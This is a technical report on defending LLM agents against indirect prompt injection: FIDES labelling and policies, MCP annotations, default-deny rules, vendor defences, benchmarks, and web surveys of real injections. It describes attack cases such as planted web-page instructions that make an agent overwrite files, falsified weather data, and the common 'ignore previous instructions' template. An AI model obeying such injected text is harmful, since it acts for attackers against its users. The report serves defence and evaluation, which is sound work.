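The total work grows only in proportion to the number of tools. Whether an email search tool is dangerous depends on what else the agent can do, and 40 tools form 780 pairs. But labels carry the data's history from one tool to the next, so the team can write one policy for each tool instead of considering every pair.

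Some of the 120 items are short, but others depend on the details of outside software. Microsoft's policy for posting in a work chat, which checks that every channel member may read the message, is about 20 lines long. It gets the members from a second tool, which identifies each one in a field called "userId". If an update renamed that field, the list of members would be empty, because Rego normally skips missing fields when it builds a list. The policy would then find nobody without permission and let the message through. To prevent this, the team has to retest its policies whenever a supplier changes a tool, even one that the agent itself never calls.

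### Defaults that reduce the work

A team can avoid much of this work by assigning built-in policies and letting the software infer the labels. Microsoft suggests assuming that anything in a tool call's inputs may end up in its result. The software can then treat results from tools that reach outside sources as untrusted, and results from tools that require a login as private. A few general rules replace the 40 label functions, but the labels are coarser and the software blocks more actions.

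The software can also choose policies from MCP's tool annotations, which are optional hints that a tool's maker provides. Separate hints indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether it can destroy data, and whether it deals with an "open world" of outside parties. Microsoft gives three examples of policies based on these hints.

| Annotation | Policy |
|---|---|
| Read-only, no contact with outside parties | Always allow |
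| Read-only, contact with outside parties | Allow if all the inputs are public |
| Destructive | Ask the user |

The second row includes a condition because a web search can leak private text through its search terms. None of these rules covers a tool that sends email, so the team would still have to write a policy for one of its most dangerous tools. An email tool does more than read, but its maker could honestly mark it as non-destructive because it adds a message and deletes nothing.

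Many tools have no annotations. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools and found annotations on 325 and output schemas on 234. At those rates, a team with 40 tools would get annotations for about 7 and output schemas for about 5. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* found no annotations on only 26.0% of tools in a larger sample, but a single publisher heavily influences that sample. Even when a tool has the hint about destruction, the hint is often useless because it means nothing for read-only tools. Only 12.9% of the tools carried it where it applied.

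Under MCP's rules, software should assume the worst about a tool without annotations, including that it may destroy data. Under Microsoft's third policy, every call to such a tool would need approval. Leaving out annotations therefore saves the developer work but means users have to answer more approval requests.

Annotations can also be wrong. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's own blog, warns that a server labelled read-only can still delete files, and that software must not rely on annotations from untrusted servers. Even an accurate annotation can mislead, since "outside" may mean outside the company's network or outside one computer. A tool that searches the company's customer-support records might count as internal, although strangers wrote most of the text in them.

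Software could instead infer the labels from the tools' descriptions. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested a system that predicts, without looking at a tool's code, which outside data the tool brings in. People who read the code judged the predictions correct for 93.7% of tools. At that rate, a team with 40 tools would have two or three wrong labels to find. Checking 40 suggestions should take less time than writing 40 functions, but a tired developer may approve a wrong label.

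### When a developer forgets a label

The May 2026 release of FIDES treated data from unlabelled tools as trusted and public by default. In the release post, Microsoft asked developers whether they would prefer a stricter default.

Suppose a developer adds a tool that reads web pages and forgets to label it. The agent reads a page with a planted instruction to overwrite a configuration file. The context still counts as trusted, so the policy on writing files allows the call without prompting the user. The developer's tests would also look normal, because the agent would complete its ordinary tasks without interruption.

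Under the stricter default, unlabelled data counts as untrusted, so a missing label soon blocks a harmless action and gives the developer a reason to find out why. Some teams will dislike this default because an agent with many unlabelled tools would keep stopping until somebody labelled them.

In a June 2026 copy of Microsoft's documentation, unlabelled tool output is untrusted and public by default, which differs from the default in the release post. Microsoft describes this as failing closed, which is true for trust but not for secrecy. In the GitHub example, if a developer had forgotten to label the file-reading tool, the project's passwords would have been marked as public, and the rule against posting private data in a comment would not have kept them from being posted.

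The same documentation describes a fallback that gives an unlabelled tool's result the combined label of its inputs. This suits a tool that only reformats text. But if a tool fetches a web page from an address the user typed, the fallback would label the page as trusted because the address is trusted, even though the page is not. The two rules give that page opposite labels, so a team should test what its version does and label every tool that brings in outside data.

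Labelling a tool can take only a few lines of code. Microsoft's sample tool for reading a GitHub issue has eight lines of label code, two of them comments, and its file-writing tool needs one setting. Choosing the labels is harder, because the developer has to know who can write to each source and who may read it. Microsoft advises against using FIDES for prototypes if labelling would slow the team down, since the team can add the configuration later. A team that puts a prototype into use before doing so can easily end up with unlabelled tools.

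FIDES has a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything. A team can use it to see which actions its policies would have stopped, and turn on enforcement once false alarms are rare enough. This helps find policies that are too strict, but it is much less useful for finding tools wrongly treated as trusted, because that error doesn't cause a violation.

### Denying tools by default

Specialists from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the SANS Institute recommend the opposite default in guidance published in September 2026. A policy engine refuses every tool call that no rule permits, so a tool can't run if the team forgot to write a rule for it. Help Net Security reports that the specialists consider this the most critical design pattern for securing agents. They suggest Open Policy Agent or Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed.

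They also want companies to enforce the user's permissions when the agent retrieves data. If an employee can't open a record in the normal application, an agent working for her shouldn't be able to fetch it either. The company can use its existing access system instead of relabelling the records. AWS's *Agentic security* similarly presents the guidance as an extension of what security teams already do. But these permissions don't protect data the employee is allowed to see. An injection can still make the agent send her own emails to an attacker, so the team also needs rules on outgoing actions.

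With default-deny policies alone, 40 tools need about 40 rules instead of 120 items. This protects less, because the policy engine doesn't track where the data came from. For example, if a rule lets a customer-service agent refund up to $500, an injection could still obtain a $499 refund.

The rules also need maintenance. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* warns that managing policies becomes intractable without proper tools as the number of agent tools grows. AWS sells such tools, but its examples are convincing:

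- One rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers. Another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Because a prohibition overrides a permission in Cedar, gold customers get no refunds at all.
- A rule permits bulk discounts except on limited editions. An editor adds a condition so that the exception applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The rule now looks stricter because it is longer, but it permits a discount on 73 limited-edition items that it used to block.

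AWS's software drafts Cedar policies from plain language and then analyses them mathematically. It can prove that a rule permits everything or nothing, find conflicts, and show whether an edited policy permits more than the old version did. But it can't detect when a logically sound rule differs from what the company wanted, such as when an administrator types $5,000 instead of $500.

The guidance also covers systems that watch for unusual behaviour. Software built to monitor people tends to misread agents. For example, a coding agent that starts many processes at once looks abnormal even when it is working properly. The specialists therefore recommend collecting at least 30 days of data on normal behaviour before tuning any detection rules, starting with the highest-risk agents. Default-deny rules, by contrast, work from the first day. Collecting the data involves more waiting than labour,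 but Help Net Security points out that the highest-risk agents keep running in the meantime.

### Moving the labels to the tool's maker

Companies duplicate much of the labelling. If 1,000 companies use the same server with 11 tools and each writes its own label function for every tool, they write 11,000 functions when the server's maker could have written 11. The maker also knows better than its customers which fields an outsider can fill in.

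GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to tool results if the customer adds a line to the configuration. The server puts the labels in MCP's existing general-purpose metadata field, so software that doesn't understand them can ignore them. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has experimental support for the labels, but it enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's own server.

Assigning the labels still requires judgement. Microsoft's description of the feature treats files and issues from a private project as trusted. The code that GitHub published in May 2026, documented in pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), labels files from a private project as trusted but never labels issues as trusted, because an attacker may control their text. GitHub's choice is safer, since an employee might paste a customer's email into a private issue, but an agent working through a company's private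 issues will need approval more often.

Microsoft plans to work with the Model Context Protocol (MCP) community on a standard for labels and policies. GitHub and OpenAI had already drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations by March 2026. A late-November copy of MCP's index lists no such proposal as accepted or final, so developers can't yet expect ordinary servers to provide labels.

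A standard would not ensure that the labels are accurate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) questions for judging new annotations distinguish between a hint, which is useful even if some servers get it wrong, and a contract, which is useful only if it is accurate. Security labels are much closer to contracts. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that MCP require labels from every server, and adds that companies might have to limit agents to trusted suppliers or require certification of the labels before connecting a tool.

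Even if every supplier provided accurate labels, the team in the 40-tool example would still have to write the 40 policies, because these depend on the company. Suppliers could take over the other 80 of the 120 items, which are the output schemas and label functions. For example, GitHub can label a file as private, but only the company using it can decide whether a contractor may receive a summary of that file.

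### Evidence on developer time

No published study appears to measure how many hours a team needs to label a real agent's tools and write policies for them, or how much maintenance follows. The available figures cover only parts of this work or other kinds of software.

*ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules on coding agents through the computer's operating system. Coding agents running on GPT-5.5 translated 607 existing plain-language policies into 1,283 lines of rules in 34 minutes, or about 3.4 seconds per policy. That time doesn't include deciding what the policies should be. Two other AI agents checked all the policies, and people reviewed 100 of them. About two thirds of the rule clauses only notify somebody of an action, and a mistake in one of those matters less than one in a rule that blocks.

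*Filament* (2026), which describes an information-flow control system for the programming language Rust, also reports how much annotation ordinary programs needed. A Battleship game needed 2 calls to the system's security functions, and a Spotify client needed 23. An email program needed the most annotations, because much of its data was secret and much of its code handled that data. These counts suggest that the applications that most need protection take the most work. They may understate the work for agents, because Filament can infer many labels from a program's code, while an agent's developer often can't see the code behind an outside tool.

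Automatic drafting could save the most time. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a system that turns an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and company documents into Cedar policies. One language model drafts the rules and another criticises them. The researchers built it because they think writing such rules by hand does not scale. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* surveyed permission designs in May 2026 and listed four papers in which a model drafts policies for a person to review, but no products that work this way.

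The closest thing to a schedule is an SC Media article by an employee of the security company Sophos. He lists seven controls that he estimates a team can introduce within one to six months, such as sandboxes and keeping passwords out of the agent's reach. Another of the seven is a separate program that makes all network calls on the agent's behalf. He found no project that fully provides this, so a team that wants it has to build part of it. His range is the time until the controls are in place, not the hours of work they take.

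A team can make its own rough estimate by timing a few tools. If each of the 120 items took 15 minutes, the first version would take 30 hours; at two hours each, it would take 240 hours, or six working weeks for one person. If suppliers changed four of the 40 tools every month, the team would have to recheck up to 12 items a month. The tools to time first are those that send data out or bring in text from strangers, because a wrong label there does the most damage and a built-in policy is least likely to fit.

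## What has reached products, and why much research has not

Most defences that products run by default work by training the model, scanning what it reads or reviewing its actions before it takes them. By late 2026, information-flow control was available in products only as an opt-in experiment.

### Defences in products

In the table, a default defence runs unless someone turns it off. Optional and experimental defences are off until someone turns them on, and an experimental one also comes with its maker's warning that it is unfinished. The last column gives the date of the newest evidence, because a vendor can change a setting without announcing it. Dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise.

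| Defence | Product | Status | History | Newest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Claude Code, paid personal and Team plans | Default for new sessions | Preview in March, default from 14 August | October |
| Auto mode | Most other Claude apps, same plans | Default announced | Announced on 22 October for the following week | October |
| Auto mode | Claude Code, Enterprise plan, API and cloud platforms | Optional, default announced | In August, Anthropic planned the change within about a month | October |
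| Probes that scan tool results | Claude Code in auto mode | Default | In place by August | August |
| Auto-review | OpenAI's Codex | Optional mode | In use by July, new version around the start of August | August |
| Lockdown Mode | ChatGPT | Optional | 13 February for organisations, 4 June for personal accounts | June |
| User Alignment Critic | Chrome's auto browse | Default, part of the feature | Google described it in 2025 | August |
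| Agent Origin Sets | Chrome's auto browse | Partly released | A simpler version came first | August |
| FIDES | Microsoft Agent Framework | Experimental | 20 May, from version 1.3.0 | June |
| FIDES | GitHub Copilot CLI | Experimental, behind a flag | June | June |
| Labels on tool results | GitHub's MCP server | Optional | June | June |

Auto mode went from preview to default in about five months. Anthropic first offered it to Team customers, advising them in *Auto mode for Claude Code* to keep using it in isolated environments. By August, Anthropic was recommending manual review mainly for high-stakes changes to live systems. The move has been slower for business customers, because Anthropic left the setting optional for them so that administrators could review the change. In October it was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before switching their organisations.

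Lockdown Mode is now available to more accounts but remains a setting for cautious users. The June release included free accounts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. For everyone else, OpenAI relies partly on "Elevated Risk" warning labels on some features, such as network access in Codex. It says it will remove each label once it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use.

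Berschadski (2026) writes in *Future Mode Part 2* that Google's critic is already part of auto browse, the feature that lets Gemini operate Chrome, but that Google is still extending its limits on which sites an agent can use. Companies that pay for Chrome Enterprise Premium can also apply their data-loss prevention rules to agents, so a rule that stops an employee from pasting financial data into a public chatbot also stops her agent from doing so.

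The default defences all work without the customer having to describe her systems first. Auto mode, for example, runs without a list of trusted destinations, though it works better with one. FIDES needs labels and policies to be of much use, so a vendor can't simply turn it on for every customer.

### Has any mainstream agent adopted CaMeL or Dual LLM?

In August 2026, a Sophos employee wrote in SC Media that no mainstream agent harness (the software that runs a model's tool loop) had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern. He named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI, and added that no production-grade version of CaMeL existed.

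Microsoft had already released the FIDES module in its Agent Framework. Once a developer turns the module on, it follows the Dual LLM pattern by default. But the framework is a toolkit for building agents, and Microsoft's documentation marks the module as experimental. The quarantined model can answer only one question at a time, with no follow-up. Microsoft was still asking developers how much an approval request should explain.

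The second is GitHub Copilot CLI, a finished agent that people can install. With the experimental flag on, it checks labels before some tool calls, which is a partial form of information-flow control. Microsoft mentions no quarantined model or fixed plan, so Copilot CLI has neither CaMeL nor Dual LLM.

The claim holds for finished agents with either pattern on by default, though at least one large company has released working code. Chrome is consistent with the claim because its main model still reads the web page directly, although Google calls Chrome's critic partially inspired by CaMeL.

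Even simple hard limits are often optional. The SC Media article reports that most harnesses come with some kind of sandbox but that users usually have to turn it on, as in Claude Code and OpenClaw. Even when it is on, a sandbox can't stop an agent with internet access from leaking a password it legitimately holds.

### What customers report

The available accounts of daily use come from customers whom Anthropic chose to feature. Anthropic's announcement describes Adobe's use of auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), also published on Anthropic's site, presents interviews with staff at three other companies.

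| Company | Use of auto mode | Where a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Building and checking price and promotion pages for more than 90 countries | Engineers review the finished changes |
| Nuro (self-driving technology) | Coding, and research agents that run overnight | One engineer checks each code review that Claude writes for him before it goes out |
| Gusto (software for small businesses) | Coding, log audits and compiling daily notes | One engineer checks every tool call that touches live infrastructure |
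| Garner Health (healthcare technology) | Default for all 550 employees | The platform engineering manager doesn't let auto mode approve messages or emails to other people |

Before auto mode existed, Nuro engineer Kai Zhou built a similar prototype, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person on Slack. He dropped it when auto mode came out. He now runs three or four sessions at once, and says one agent worked from 10 pm to 5 am and produced three pull requests.

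The third column shows that people at all four companies kept some decisions for themselves, mostly about changes to live systems and anything that reaches colleagues. Two also use hard limits. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands in their settings, and Gusto routes its MCP traffic through a proxy that restricts tools and inspects prompts.

Auto mode refused at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's session transcripts since mid-May. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but a count of refusals doesn't show how many were correct. In March, Anthropic reported a false positive rate of 0.4%. At that rate, false alarms alone would cause a refusal in about 10% of sessions if auto mode reviewed 26 harmless actions in each (1 − 0.996²⁶). One Gusto engineer says the refusals he saw made sense. None of the companies reports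 how many harmful actions auto mode missed.

Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This explains why customers like auto mode, but it is not evidence of safety, because a product with no checks would work even longer between interruptions.

There seems to be no independent survey of which defences companies run. In a survey on permissions, Salerno and colleagues asked 107 respondents how people handle approval requests. Microsoft asserts that most agents in production rely on a defensive system prompt or a hand-written list of allowed actions, but it gives no sample and made the claim while introducing its own alternative. Adoption outside the large vendors is therefore largely unknown.

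### Why most published defences stay in papers

Wang and colleagues classified 41 papers on defences that had appeared by 20 October 2025. Their count only partly supports the idea that much of the research has not reached products because the defences are too hard to install.

| What a team has to change | Number of defences |
|---|---|
| Add a component outside the agent's loop | 22 |
| Change the structure of the prompt | 8 |
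| Replace the model | 4 |
| Rebuild much of the agent | 7 |

More than half of the defences work as plug-ins. Only the 11 defences in the last two rows require something most teams would refuse to do or couldn't do. A company that rents its model can use the four that replace the model only if the model's maker adopts them.

Of the 41 defences, 33 need computation beyond the agent's own, and 18 of these run another language model. Ten defences depend on a person to write policies or grant permissions. The survey's table also lists 18 of the papers as having no public code, so a product team would have to build those defences from a description.

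The most serious obstacle is that most of the defences stop agents from doing useful work. Wang and colleagues judge that 34 of the 41 can't support context-dependent tasks, in which the agent has to decide what to do from something it reads along the way, though a few of the 34 can with a person's help. People use agents largely for such tasks, for example to set up a program by following its README file. A plug-in that prevents these tasks is of little use to them, even if it takes only an hour to install.

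FIDES, one of the remaining seven, supports such a task but may still have to ask a person for approval to complete it.

Vendors of general-purpose agents serve customers with very different tasks, so they have a strong reason to choose defences that rarely block a whole type of work. This probably explains why auto mode became a default while Lockdown Mode, which removes agent mode, stayed optional.

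### Tests that differ from real use

A product team can't easily tell from a paper whether a defence would suit its users, because the usual benchmarks are easier than real work. *AgentDyn*, the newer benchmark of shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks, shows how much easier those benchmarks are.

| Average per task | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Available tools | 19.9 | 33.3 |
| Steps | 3.5 | 7.1 |
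| Applications involved | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Share of tasks that require a change of plan | 6 of 97 | 60 of 60 |

Costa and colleagues count data-dependent tasks more broadly, and their count implies about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. On either count, a defence can score well on AgentDojo by making the agent keep to its first plan and ignore outside instructions. A real checkout page might tell the agent to log in first, and an agent that ignores this can't finish the purchase.

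AgentDyn tested ten defences, and its main comparison covers nine of them with GPT-4o. Repeating the user's request, spotlighting and Prompt Guard 2 gave too little protection. The ProtectAI and PIGuard guard models cut task completion to nearly zero because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from attacks. CaMeL and DRIFT, which depend on an initial plan, lost much of their usefulness, as did Progent, which had trouble assigning the right permissions across a larger set of tools. AgentDyn concluded that none of the nine performed well enough for real deployment.

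AgentDyn, by contrast, probably overstates how much defences reduce an agent's usefulness. Every task in it includes a helpful outside instruction that the agent has to follow, so an agent whose defence removes all such instructions fails every task. The same defence would do less harm to an assistant that mostly summarises email.

Wang and colleagues built another benchmark, AgentPI, around five ways a task can depend on what the agent reads. The agent may have to choose a tool, fill in an input, follow an if–then condition, make a calculation or carry out instructions that the user told it to follow. The attacks imitate legitimate data. For example, if a user wants a trip cancelled if there are storms, the attacker plants a false weather report instead of an order to cancel.

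Two defences, Progent and MELON, stopped nearly all attacks that tried to switch the agent to a different tool. They did little against attacks that changed an input, a condition or a calculation, because the resulting tool call looked like part of the task. With Progent, the agent also completed fewer than 30% of the tasks when there was no attack. It ran faster than the undefended agent only because Progent refused so much work early on. Methods that only mark or rephrase text left the agent about as useful as before and gave almost no protection.

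Another weakness of the benchmarks is that their attacks are fixed. All five established benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined use attack templates written in advance. AgentDyn reuses AgentDojo's standard attack text by default, so it makes the user's task more realistic but not the attacker's behaviour. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), defences that check actions instead of text had not yet faced the kind of adaptive test that broke 12 earlier defences. Products face adaptive attackers once people find them worth attacking, as Rehberger's attack on auto mode showed.

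The models in these studies are also old. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-4o mini, partly because of its low price. The newest models tested in AgentDyn include GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both well behind the models of late 2026. A newer model may resist the attacks on its own, so an added defence may be less valuable in a product than it looks in the paper. But a newer model may also work better within strict limits, as GPT-5 did in Prudentia. Testing on old models could therefore overstate or understate the case for hard limits.

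A product's defence also needs regular upkeep, and a paper describes a defence at only one moment. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that a company cannot solve indirect injection once and move on. Anthropic and OpenAI both revised their action reviewers during 2026. Few research groups have the staff or the continuing supply of real sessions to do the same.

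### How often injections occur on the web

Companies may also have held back from deploying defences because few have seen a serious attack. The value of a defence depends on how often harmful injections reach the agent, and two studies of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, give some idea of how often that happens.

Google searched several monthly snapshots, each with 2 to 3 billion web pages, for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". It then used Gemini to classify whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page's normal content, and people reviewed the results. The first search mostly found articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to improve a company's standing in AI answers, and requests that AI systems stay away. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading.

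Google found few attempts to steal data and little sign of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. Some pages contained instructions for the reader's AI assistant to delete all the files on the computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google reported a 32% increase in malicious cases over three months but gave no absolute numbers, so it could mean a rise from 100 to 132.

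In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had put about 81% of the injections on their own sites. Only 1.8% came from comments and other user posts, which let an attacker place an injection on somebody else's site.

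The researchers found more cases through two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. The table shows the apparent aims of the injections, some of which count under more than one aim.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
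| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The most common template tells the AI to ignore its previous instructions and return random numbers. Many of the site owners using these templates are trying to keep out unwanted automated visitors, so they mostly target data collectors rather than a user's email assistant. But the first row includes 157 attempts to make the system run a harmful command, such as deleting a database.

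Most of the injections wouldn't work. In 5,200 trials, researchers asked 13 models to summarise a page. Smaller models obeyed up to 8% of the injections when they received the page as plain text, but compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

Both studies probably undercount attacks, because a search for familiar phrases misses those written as ordinary-looking requests, and the archive leaves out private email, shared documents, chats and most social media. The public record of vulnerabilities is incomplete too. The Next Web reports that researchers hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft through the agents' connections to GitHub's automation service, and that all three companies paid rewards but published no advisories.

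### What a defence is worth at these rates

A rough calculation shows what the low rates mean for a buyer. Let n be the number of outside items that an agent reads in a year, p the share with a harmful injection, s the chance that the agent follows one, and L the loss when it does. A defence that stopped every attack would save

n × p × s × L

per year. Khodayari and colleagues found commands or attempted data theft on at most 151 pages, or roughly 1 in 8 million of the pages they searched. Suppose that a company's agents read a million random web pages a year, that they would follow 1% of harmful injections, and that each success costs $100,000. The expected loss is about $126 a year. A check at CAITLYN's price of $0.001 per item would cost $1,000.

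Now suppose the agents answer a public support inbox that receives 10,000 messages a year, and 1 in 1,000 contains a deliberate attack. With the same values for s and L, the expected loss is $10,000 and the check costs $10. The $100,000 figure is arbitrary, but it affects both cases equally. The cases differ in whether strangers have a reason to write to the agent.

False alarms follow the same pattern. On random web pages, the detector from the earlier example (95% recall, 1% false positive rate) would raise about 1,300 false alarms for each injection it caught. Most of the injections it caught would be pranks or notices to data collectors.

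The calculation uses the average loss, but a company that could be ruined by one leaked database has good reason to pay more than that for protection. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated, because agents can now do more damage and attackers can use agents to automate their work. In the web example, the check pays for itself once 1 page in a million carries a harmful injection, about eight times the measured rate. If harmful injections kept growing by 32% every three months, they would reach 1 page in a million in a little under two years.
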